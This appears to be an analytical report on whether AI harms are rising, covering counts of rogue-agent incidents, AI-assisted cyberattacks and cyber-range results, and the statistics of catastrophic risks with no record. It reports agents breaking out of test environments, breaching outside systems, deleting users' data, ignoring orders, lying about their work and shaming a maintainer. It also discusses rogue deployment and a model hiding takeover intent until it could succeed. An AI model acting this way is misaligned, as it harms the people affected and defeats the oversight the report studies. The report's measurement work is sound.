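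One case can also include many separate actions. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers traced a swarm of OpenAI agents across the web. They found that the agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, left more than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer statistics task on text-sharing sites, and requested one page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times. An analyst could count this as one incident, three, or tens of thousands.

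Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests. These are single actions, most of them by Mythos 5, so they are unrelated to OpenAI's 19 cases.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, 24 of them from public documents. Anthropic's system cards are the source of 21 of those 24, including 13 about one model, Mythos Preview. METR included every incident it found described in enough detail, and Anthropic had published the most detail, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents behave worse than other companies' agents. Ranking developers based on this list would penalize them for publishing more.

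The Observatory gets its incidents from X, the social network, where people post screenshots of what their chatbots and agents have done. It looks for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers don't share, and for related behaviour such as plain disobedience. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, set out the method:

1. Software collects posts that mention AI alongside words suggesting scheming or shock, and that include an image or a link to a shared chat.
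2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant and keeps the borderline ones.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the text and images and scores the evidence out of 9, choosing the lower score when in doubt.
4. Posts that score at least 5 go forward. The researchers merge posts about the same event and drop those about experiments.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, this procedure reduced about 3.4 million posts to 183,420 possible reports, then to 895 credible ones, and then to 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182. The total therefore depends heavily on how strictly the model scores, although on a test set of 52 posts it agreed with human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other.

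Published data answer few of the questions that a reader might ask of these numbers:

| Question | OpenAI's 19 cases | Episodes under examination | Observatory's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did agents misbehave more often per task? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Were more agents running? | Yes | Yes, at least at OpenAI | Yes |
| Did agents have wider permissions? | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, but nobody has measured it |
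| Did harm per case grow? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did people look harder? | Yes, after July | Yes | Possibly, since more people posted |

### Faster growth than the general talk about AI

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people on X were simply talking more about AI's failures. They compared two periods of 32 days, at the start and end of their data:

| | 12 October–12 November 2025 | 9 February–12 March 2026 | Growth |
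|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Possible reports of scheming | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Incidents grew much faster than general complaints about AI, and the share of possible reports that counted as incidents nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%. This is the best evidence in the three counts that something besides public attention changed.

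It still doesn't isolate the agents' behaviour. A post needs clear evidence to score 5, so if users began sharing fuller transcripts, more reports would qualify even if agents behaved as before. The researchers say the rise could come from more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in how people report, or changes in models' tendency to misbehave.

July's total looks less dramatic beside these earlier figures. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 incidents for July and 158 for June, or 9.9 and 5.3 a day, but the rate had already reached 10.0 a day in February and March. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) puts the year's total at 1,664 by 9 August, an average of about 7.5 a day. June was therefore a quiet month, which makes July's increase look steeper. The Observatory may have changed its method since March, which would make both this comparison and any longer trend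 across the two sets of figures unreliable.

The jump from June to July is too large to be chance if the incidents are independent, but they may not be. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from multiple developers in July about OpenAI's then-newest model. Posts about a new model can surge because it behaves worse than the old one, or because thousands of people are trying it in the same two weeks and discussing what they find.

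The OECD's news monitor then added the announcement of the July total to its own database as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which increased the database's count by one.

### More agents or worse agents

Growth in the recorded total is the product of growth in agent tasks, in incidents per task and in the reporting probability.

Suppose the 1.7-fold growth in possible reports reflects how much more willing people had become to report. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 then leaves a 2.9-fold increase from the combined change in agent use and misbehaviour per task. Misbehaviour per task hardly changed if people gave agents three times as many tasks, and fell by about 40% if they gave them five times as many.

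Fortune reported in March that Codex's weekly tokens had risen fivefold, so a fivefold rise in agents' tasks over those four months or so is plausible. But Fortune's figure covers one product and counts tokens, and nobody publishes the number of tasks that all agents carry out. The adjustment for reporting is also debatable. Real incidents generate posts too, so dividing by 1.7 removes some of the real growth in incidents. Without the adjustment, a fivefold rise in tasks would still account for practically all of the increase.

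More agents are clearly running, since Codex has gained users and they are giving it longer jobs. Agents' permissions are harder to track. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's tools as a significant factor in incidents, and cites a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer left it unusable. Users have since connected agents to their email, their companies' databases and, in at least one case, a cryptocurrency treasury. These examples suggest that permissions have widened, but no developer publishes the share of its agents that can delete a database or spend money.

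Many of the companies' own cases came from tests. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do, and that experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. The models were also still pursuing the security tasks they had been set. The same model would have caused fewer incidents in a better-sealed environment, so a rise in such cases could reflect careless containment as much as a change in the agents. Anthropic's laboratory tests of models' propensity to misbehave are more direct evidence about the agents, though they don't measure behaviour in ordinary use. In those tests, Anthropic's newest models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5.

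The closest thing to a published rate also comes from Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later admitted to a fourth that the scan had missed. If the fourth was among the same transcripts, the rate becomes about one in 35,000. There is no earlier scan to compare this with, so it can't show whether the rate is rising.

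### Harm in the known cases

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgments are reasonable, since an intrusion into a health system can be serious even if it does little damage, though a severity scale based on outcomes would put this one near the bottom.

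OpenAI told ITPro that it had found no other incident that matched the Hugging Face break-in in severity or scale. It also said that it was reviewing the cases with the worst effects on outsiders first, alongside lower-severity abuse such as spam-like activity. This order is a sensible way to protect victims, but it means that newly disclosed cases will tend to be milder over time, so average severity will appear to fall.

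The Observatory's incidents range from petty to expensive. In July's reporting, Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym-goer whose agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class. The agent apologised but could not restore the other person's place. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give several costlier examples:

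| What the AI system was connected to | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A user's hard drive | Deleted all of its contents, including years of photographs and client work |
| A system holding student work | Deleted the infrastructure containing 2.5 years of submissions |
| A cryptocurrency treasury | Gave away tokens worth about $270,000, after which the price fell 60% |
| Amazon's cloud infrastructure | Caused a 13-hour outage |

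The most serious example is a lawsuit alleging that an OpenAI chatbot was linked to a murder-suicide. The researchers doubt that this was a clear case of scheming, because the chatbot may not have understood that it was acting against OpenAI's rules. They have similar doubts about the deletions and the outage, where the agents may have misread an instruction or failed to foresee what a command would do. The distinction matters for forecasting because more capable models should make fewer mistakes of that kind, while an agent that knowingly conceals what it is doing may become more dangerous as its abilities improve.

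The Observatory found that most incidents did no significant harm but that a growing proportion were rated more severe. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) took this to mean that the consequences were becoming more serious. According to Eastern Eye, however, the higher ratings reflected the degree of deception or misalignment involved, not the amount of damage.

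In the original data, the highest score for scheming was 8 out of 9, which only one incident received. After a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to matplotlib, a popular piece of software for drawing charts, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The post was unpleasant for the volunteer, but it did far less harm than the 13-hour outage. A growing share of high scores would be worrying evidence about agents' propensities, but it wouldn't show whether the average incident was doing more harm.

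### New searches through old logs

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI began a review and found further cases in which agents had left their test environments, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, citing Reuters. Anthropic then searched its own transcripts. Outside researchers followed traces on public websites and found activity that neither company had announced.

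Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, before any of this searching began. A chart of cases by date of disclosure would rise through late summer and autumn, even though the most known cases occurred in late spring. That late-spring peak might exist only because the reviewers searched that period most thoroughly.

Automated monitoring can also raise incident counts, even without a scandal. AiNews reports that OpenAI uses a model to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. The system caught every incident that employees had reported, and others that would have gone undetected. A company that replaced staff reports with such a system would record more incidents even if its agents behaved no differently.

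Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If that is right, the problem could be growing even if the count stays flat, particularly if newer agents are better at hiding what they do. The Observatory can also miss incidents because it depends on users noticing misbehaviour and being willing to post about it. Developers, who wrote most of the posts it used this year, are presumably better than most people at noticing misbehaviour, but confidentiality will stop some of them from posting.

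### Warnings or leftovers

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare minor incidents to near misses in aviation, which can expose a weakness before a plane crashes. Agents have already ignored direct orders and lied about their work in real use, whereas earlier evidence came mostly from experiments. So far they have mainly had access to code and data, where backups can undo much of the damage. The researchers argue that the same tendency to misbehave would do far more harm if agents controlled payment systems or a power grid.

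This argument can hold even if misbehaviour per task doesn't rise, so it is hard to refute by pointing to a falling incident rate. But it depends on people handing over such control before the agents become more reliable.

Others also saw the summer's events as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of them at Level 2 on the institute's 0-to-5 scale of loss-of-control risk. According to Scientific American, the UK's AI Security Institute said the behaviour in its own tests was more severe than it had anticipated. Its surprise is informative because testing such models is its job. This is evidence about what agents can do, but a single round of tests cannot establish how fast the danger is growing.

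A sceptic could argue that agents have probably done odd things for as long as people have used them, and that the companies only recently went back to look. That would explain the timing of the disclosures well, but it fits the Observatory's figures less well, because they come from a continuous feed of public posts and incidents there grew faster than general complaints. Greater use is the likelier explanation for much of that growth.

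If the sceptic is right that agents were already reaching outside systems in May without anyone raising the alarm, part of the rise in recorded cases isn't real, but the earlier count understated the problem. At most, the three numbers show that agents now misbehave more often in total, mainly because there are more of them doing more work. It is not known whether a given task has become riskier.

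### What developers would need to publish

*We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that researchers search real agent runs for scheming and divide the number they find by the total number of runs. Developers hold the necessary logs. To make the result comparable over time, they would have to publish at least the hours their agents worked, what those agents had permission to do, and how thoroughly anyone had looked for misbehaviour. The last of these allows a correction:

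Estimated incidents = cases found ÷ (share of logs searched × share of incidents that a search catches)

The figures below are invented.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 30 million |
| Share of logs searched | 10% | 60% |
| Share of incidents that a search catches | 50% | 80% |
| Cases found | 20 | 144 |
| Estimated incidents | 400 | 300 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 40 | 10 |

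The company finds seven times as many cases in the second quarter as in the first, although the estimated number of incidents has fallen by 25% and the rate by 75%. The estimate assumes that the company searched a random sample of its logs. If it searched the most suspicious logs first, the estimate would be too high.

The share of incidents that a search catches is the hardest figure to obtain. A developer could plant known examples in its logs and see how many the search finds. It could also run two separate searches and estimate the total from their overlap, as ecologists do when they mark and release fish and then count the marked ones in a second catch. If one search finds 30 incidents, the other finds 24, and 18 appear in both, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. The true total would probably be higher, because both searches are likely to miss the same well-hidden incidents.

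A company could measure a trend more easily by running one unchanged detector over random samples of logs from, say, January and October. If the detector missed the same share of incidents in both months, its misses would not affect the ratio between the two months' rates. But it would miss a larger share in October if the newer agents were better at hiding, so the company would need to repeat the planted-example test for each generation of models.

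The same table should include agents' permissions, because a shift towards agents with wider access could raise the overall incident rate even if every kind of work became safer. Developers could report hours and incidents for each level of access, and separate ordinary use from tests with relaxed safeguards.

They would also have to agree on what to count. OpenAI told ITPro that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment across training, testing and use, and that it was developing a framework. Mandatory reports cover only the gravest cases, so they won't provide a standard for the thousands of small episodes. A useful standard would specify whether to count individual actions, runs or whole incidents, such as the swarm that reached the chemistry wiki. It would also require reports to say when each case happened and when someone found it, so that outsiders could tell whether a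 month's high count reflected more incidents or more thorough searching.

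## Cyberattacks, where capability and recorded damage diverge

Between April and November 2026, AI models became much better at breaking into simulated company networks. That autumn, British officials reported an increase in real attacks that used AI, but gave no count of the attacks or estimate of the damage.

| | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best result went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a small, weakly defended test network to 12 in 12 on a hardened one | April to November 2026 |
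| Exposure | Models that anyone can download were 6–7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, and a language behind an estimated 70% of websites had two critical flaws | October 2026 |
| Recorded harm | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, with no published number | September to November 2026 |

### From a small test network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a small company network with weak defences and a planted way in, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.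 The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is the source for the times and costs below.

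| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The rise from no successes to all successes may also exaggerate the underlying improvement, because an attack fails if any essential step fails. If an attack has 32 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack in about 3% of runs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in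 about 72%. In real attacks, a model can retry a failed step or find another route, but modest gains in reliability can still produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

A second evaluator, Irregular, found a large but less abrupt improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

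In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models have since outpaced earlier projections.

### What the tests left out

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. That is a big omission, because a median attack of 15 hours would give an alert team plenty of time to notice the intruder and disconnect the affected machines.

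AISI also set up the range incorrectly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. They started roughly where an intruder who already had a foothold would. The runs are therefore better evidence of how well the models can move through a company's network than of how well they can break into it from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

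Other simplifications could have made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has less to search but also fewer people to fool and fewer forgotten accounts to exploit. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

The result does support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model qualifies for that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests the second ability almost directly, apart from the setup error and the missing defenders.

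### Who can use the strongest models

For cyberattacks, exposure depends both on how many attackers have a capable model and on how many vulnerable systems they can reach.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. The number of ChatGPT users is therefore a very poor guide to how many people could repeat the Zero Energy attack.

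Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't impose such restrictions. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, in March or April, about when Mythos Preview first completed the small test network. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in May or June 2027.

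AISI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but warned that this trend can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps by closed ones.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the downloadable predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that evaluators set it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Uren (2026), a cybersecurity columnist, therefore went too far in arguing in June that such models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. Restricting the best models can't permanently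 keep their abilities from criminals, but a delay of half a year helps companies that still have systems to update.

### How many systems are vulnerable

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked early and many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

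By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers, which a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable to see who would attack them. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation by then. The break-ins show that attackers had a working method within days. Five days without reports is much weaker evidence that mass exploitation wasn't happening, since an intruder who wants to steal data has good reason to avoid notice. In late November the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing were new. This suggests that the PHP flaws weren't used in those attacks, unless the agency meant only that the types of weakness were familiar.

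The 70% figure is the share of websites that use the language, not the share that attackers could have entered. A site is at risk only if it runs an affected version and its owner hasn't yet installed the fix, so exposure also depends on time. If 10 million sites are vulnerable and the number halves each day as owners install the fix, the total exposure is about 20 million site-days, counting the sites still unprotected at the start of each day. If the number falls by a steady percentage each day but takes a week to halve, the total is about 106 million, which gives attackers over five times as much opportunity with the same number of affected sites.

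AI affects both the number of known software flaws and the time that owners have to fix them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run on, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Each fix makes an updated computer safer, but a published fix can also show attackers where to look. When Epoch AI tested this with the Firefox web browser, the AI model GLM-5.3 turned fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A record number of fixes could therefore reduce exposure over the long run while increasing it for people who are slow to update.

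### Attacks and losses on record

British officials' accounts changed during the autumn. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November officials again said that attackers' use of flaws had not risen in line with the number discovered. Then on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

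These statements can all be true. If criminals use AI for attacks that they would have made anyway, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total doesn't. The agency launched its annual report in early November, and officials may have written it before the newest attacks showed up in their data. The NCSC has published neither the total nor the AI-assisted number, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

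The attacks used automated hacking software designed for authorised security tests. The NCSC said the software gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but worked faster than a person, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later use. One such hacking program was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. None of this measures severity, because a foothold could lead to a huge theft or to nothing.

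The best-known yearly count of data breaches ends too early to show whether damage has kept pace with capability. The American telecoms company Verizon compiles it from cases supplied by investigators, insurers and police forces. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, Verizon analysed 12,195 confirmed breaches for the year to October 2024 and more than 22,000 for the year to October 2025. That is a rise of over 80%, but Verizon's mix of contributors changes every year. The second period also ended about six months before any model had completed AISI's small test network. Comparing test results from November 2026 with breaches from October 2025 is therefore bound to show a gap, even if damage has since soared.

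The clearest official figure for losses linked to AI is for fraud, not break-ins. People who mentioned AI in investment fraud complaints to the FBI reported losing $632 million in 2025, about 7% of the $8.65 billion reported lost to investment fraud overall. Earlier FBI reports had no section on AI, so this figure can't be compared with previous years. Victims also often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI. The FBI publishes each year's totals the following April, so the 2026 losses should appear in spring 2027.

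### Why researchers could not classify the trend

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether financial firms with at least 1,000 employees had become more or less likely to suffer a data breach when hit by an AI-enabled attack. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025 and called the trend "unclassifiable" because they could estimate neither the harm nor the exposure.

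Verizon's data on harm were mixed. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon's data omit the firm's size for about 70% of the sector's breaches in each year, so a small change in how many records include it could produce the apparent fall at large firms. News databases didn't show a clear trend either. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second.

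None of these sources separates breaches by how much the attackers used AI. The researchers counted any use of AI in support of an attack and assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers use it. That assumption has some support, since Anthropic identified 793 people or groups who had broken its rules, and the median one had sought help with about 15 hacking techniques. But it avoids the problem of working out which attacks used AI only by counting nearly all sophisticated attacks as AI attacks. A criminal who used a chatbot to correct an email's grammar counts the same as one whose AI agent broke in on its own, so even a perfect count on this definition wouldn't show what better models had changed.

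Exposure was even harder to measure, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and firms rarely report failed attacks. Confirmed breaches made up 87% of the incidents Verizon recorded at large financial firms in the first year and 96% in the second. These shares are probably high because firms handle failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators once they suspect a theft, not because almost every attack succeeds. The researchers estimated that there are roughly 1,500 to 2,500 such firms in the world, but that number doesn't show how often each is attacked.

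Their conclusion covers one industry and a period before the Mythos and Astra models. The missing data still aren't available, so a similar attempt for 2026 would face the same obstacles.

### Explaining the gap

Delay is a strong explanation for the gap between the newest models' capabilities and recorded damage. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, which leaves very little time for anyone to misuse it, a victim to notice and an agency to record the case. The NCSC says that attackers mostly combine their hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with access from illegal resellers. If open-weight models are half a year behind closed ones, this autumn's attacks probably reflect what closed models could do in the spring. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, and the agency's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered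 attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. These forecasts come from well-informed people, but they aren't evidence of damage.

Safeguards probably slow misuse without preventing it. The attackers' choice of models is also some evidence that safeguards work, since criminals who could easily use the best closed models would have less reason to settle for weaker ones. But open-weight models may appeal to them because they are cheap, and the illegal resellers give some criminals access to commercial models anyway.

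Defenders have the same technology, and the record number of fixes shows that they are using it. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that autonomous defence is too immature to rely on. A software maker can find a thousand flaws with AI, but its customers still have to install the updates. The quick reaction to the PHP flaws may have prevented a wave of break-ins, although nobody has shown this.

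Total damage also depends on the number of motivated attackers. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but won't change their goals. A gang that can already get in through an old, unfixed flaw gains little from a model that can defeat a hardened network. Over the summer, several companies' advanced models reached real systems during security tests, most of them by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. The price of attacking thousands of poorly protected organisations may therefore affect total damage more than the hardest network a model can enter. If so, the fall in cost is more worrying in the short run than the success on Zero Energy.

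Poor attribution can obscure AI's share of the damage without changing the recorded total, because a company that pays a ransom records the loss whether or not it knows that the attacker used AI. If total losses for 2026 turn out to be flat, better attribution might show that AI-assisted attacks had replaced others, but it won't show a large overall increase.

Part of the gap between capability and recorded damage may come from the test conditions. The NCSC describes current AI-driven attacks as noisy and easy to detect. The noise didn't matter on a test range that nobody was monitoring, but it could seriously hinder an attack on a bank with a round-the-clock security team. The agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

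### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different, so the right data could show which ones matter most.

| Explanation | Data needed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The date of each intrusion and the model that the attacker used | Attacks rise some months after open-weight models gain an ability |
| Effective safeguards | AI companies' counts of blocked requests, and records recovered from attackers | Attackers rarely get useful help from closed models |
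| Better defence | Failed attacks, and the time owners take to install fixes | Attempts rise but a smaller share succeed |
| Few motivated attackers | Attempts against an unchanging set of decoy servers | Attempts stay roughly level |
| Poor attribution | Total losses, and detailed investigations of a random sample of attacks | Investigators find AI in many cases that victims recorded as ordinary |

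Decoy servers are probably the cheapest of these sources, and they record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose a fixed set of decoys receives 10,000 attempts in January and 40,000 in June, while an insurer's clients, whose number hasn't changed, suffer 100 breaches in each month (invented figures). If attempts on the clients grew as fast as attempts on the decoys, the share that succeeded fell by 75%. That would suggest that defences improved or that attackers made more but clumsier attempts, and it would rule out a shortage of attackers as the reason breaches didn't rise.

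Decoys mostly attract attackers who try every address they can find. A group targeting a particular bank may never touch a decoy, so banks would also have to share records of the attacks they stopped. Financial firms already report serious breaches to the authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments may hold enough of this data to classify the trend. Those governments would also need data on failed attacks to calculate a success rate.

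## Catastrophic risks that have no incident record

No AI system has caused a pandemic or taken control of a country from its people, so the recorded rate of both is zero in every year. Harm per use can fall without changing the chance of either. A chatbot's answers to distressed users might improve while the underlying model gets better at virology, and incident data would show only the first change.

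### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that n independent uses of AI have led to no catastrophe, and let p be the chance of one per use. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a clean record a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

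If a system has been used n times without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an incident per use is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true chance may be far lower, or zero.

ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or roughly 900 billion a year. If a year's messages at that pace led to no catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate would be one catastrophe per 300 billion messages. Even at that low rate, the next year's 900 billion messages would cause three catastrophes on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

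The number of messages cancels out of this calculation, so after T years of steady use without a catastrophe, the limit is 3/T catastrophes a year. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1% would therefore take about 300 years. If use quadrupled after a first year without a catastrophe, the limit for the second year would be 12 catastrophes instead of three, although the limit per message would be the same.

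A lapse at Anthropic gives a real value for n. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that software meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. If none of them contributed to an attack, the upper limit is about one attack per 44 million chats, so a billion similar chats could still lead to as many as 23 attacks. The risk from the public could be higher, since contractors probably include few would-be terrorists.

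### Why old trials stop counting

The rule of three assumes that every use carries the same chance of catastrophe. That assumption fails when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. Suppose only 1 billion of the 900 billion messages went to a model capable of designing a dangerous virus. The other 899 billion provide almost no evidence about that danger, so n falls to 1 billion and the upper limit per message becomes 900 times higher.

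Trout and colleagues raise a similar problem for insurers, who usually offer limited cover at first and expand it as claims data accumulate. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims would have come from much weaker systems. The researchers want insurers to develop catastrophe scenarios for AI instead of waiting for losses.

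All copies of a model share the same training, so a hidden tendency in one is probably present in all of them, and their uses are not independent. The hardest case is a model that would try to seize control only when it expected to succeed. Until then it would behave as well as a safe model, and we could not tell the two apart however many uneventful conversations we observed. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the related limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

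### What near misses add

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so researchers can count them. The link between the two is

Catastrophes per year = near misses per year × share of near misses that become catastrophes

The first factor is measurable in principle. Nobody knows the second for AI, and even the first depends heavily on the denominator.

Anthropic has published two figures for how often its models acted on real outside systems during security tests. One, from *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), is that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off.

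The other figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four earlier break-ins. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. The rate was one break-in per 120 million transcripts, or one per 2.3 million among the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access.

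The 21% is the most relevant of these figures for someone about to give a similar model a hacking task and an open internet connection, but none of the figures measures the rate of catastrophes. In the four break-ins, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Better test environments would prevent most accidents of this type, but they wouldn't stop a model that knew it was attacking a real company and carried on.

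A near miss is more worrying if luck prevented the harm than if several safeguards were still in place. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. This is evidence that some people may be trying and that the safeguards catch some of them. It doesn't show how many got through, or whether those who were blocked could have built a weapon.

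METR (2026) assessed the risk of an earlier step toward takeover, a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. Keeping it running while the company tried to shut it down would be much harder.

### Models built from a chain of steps

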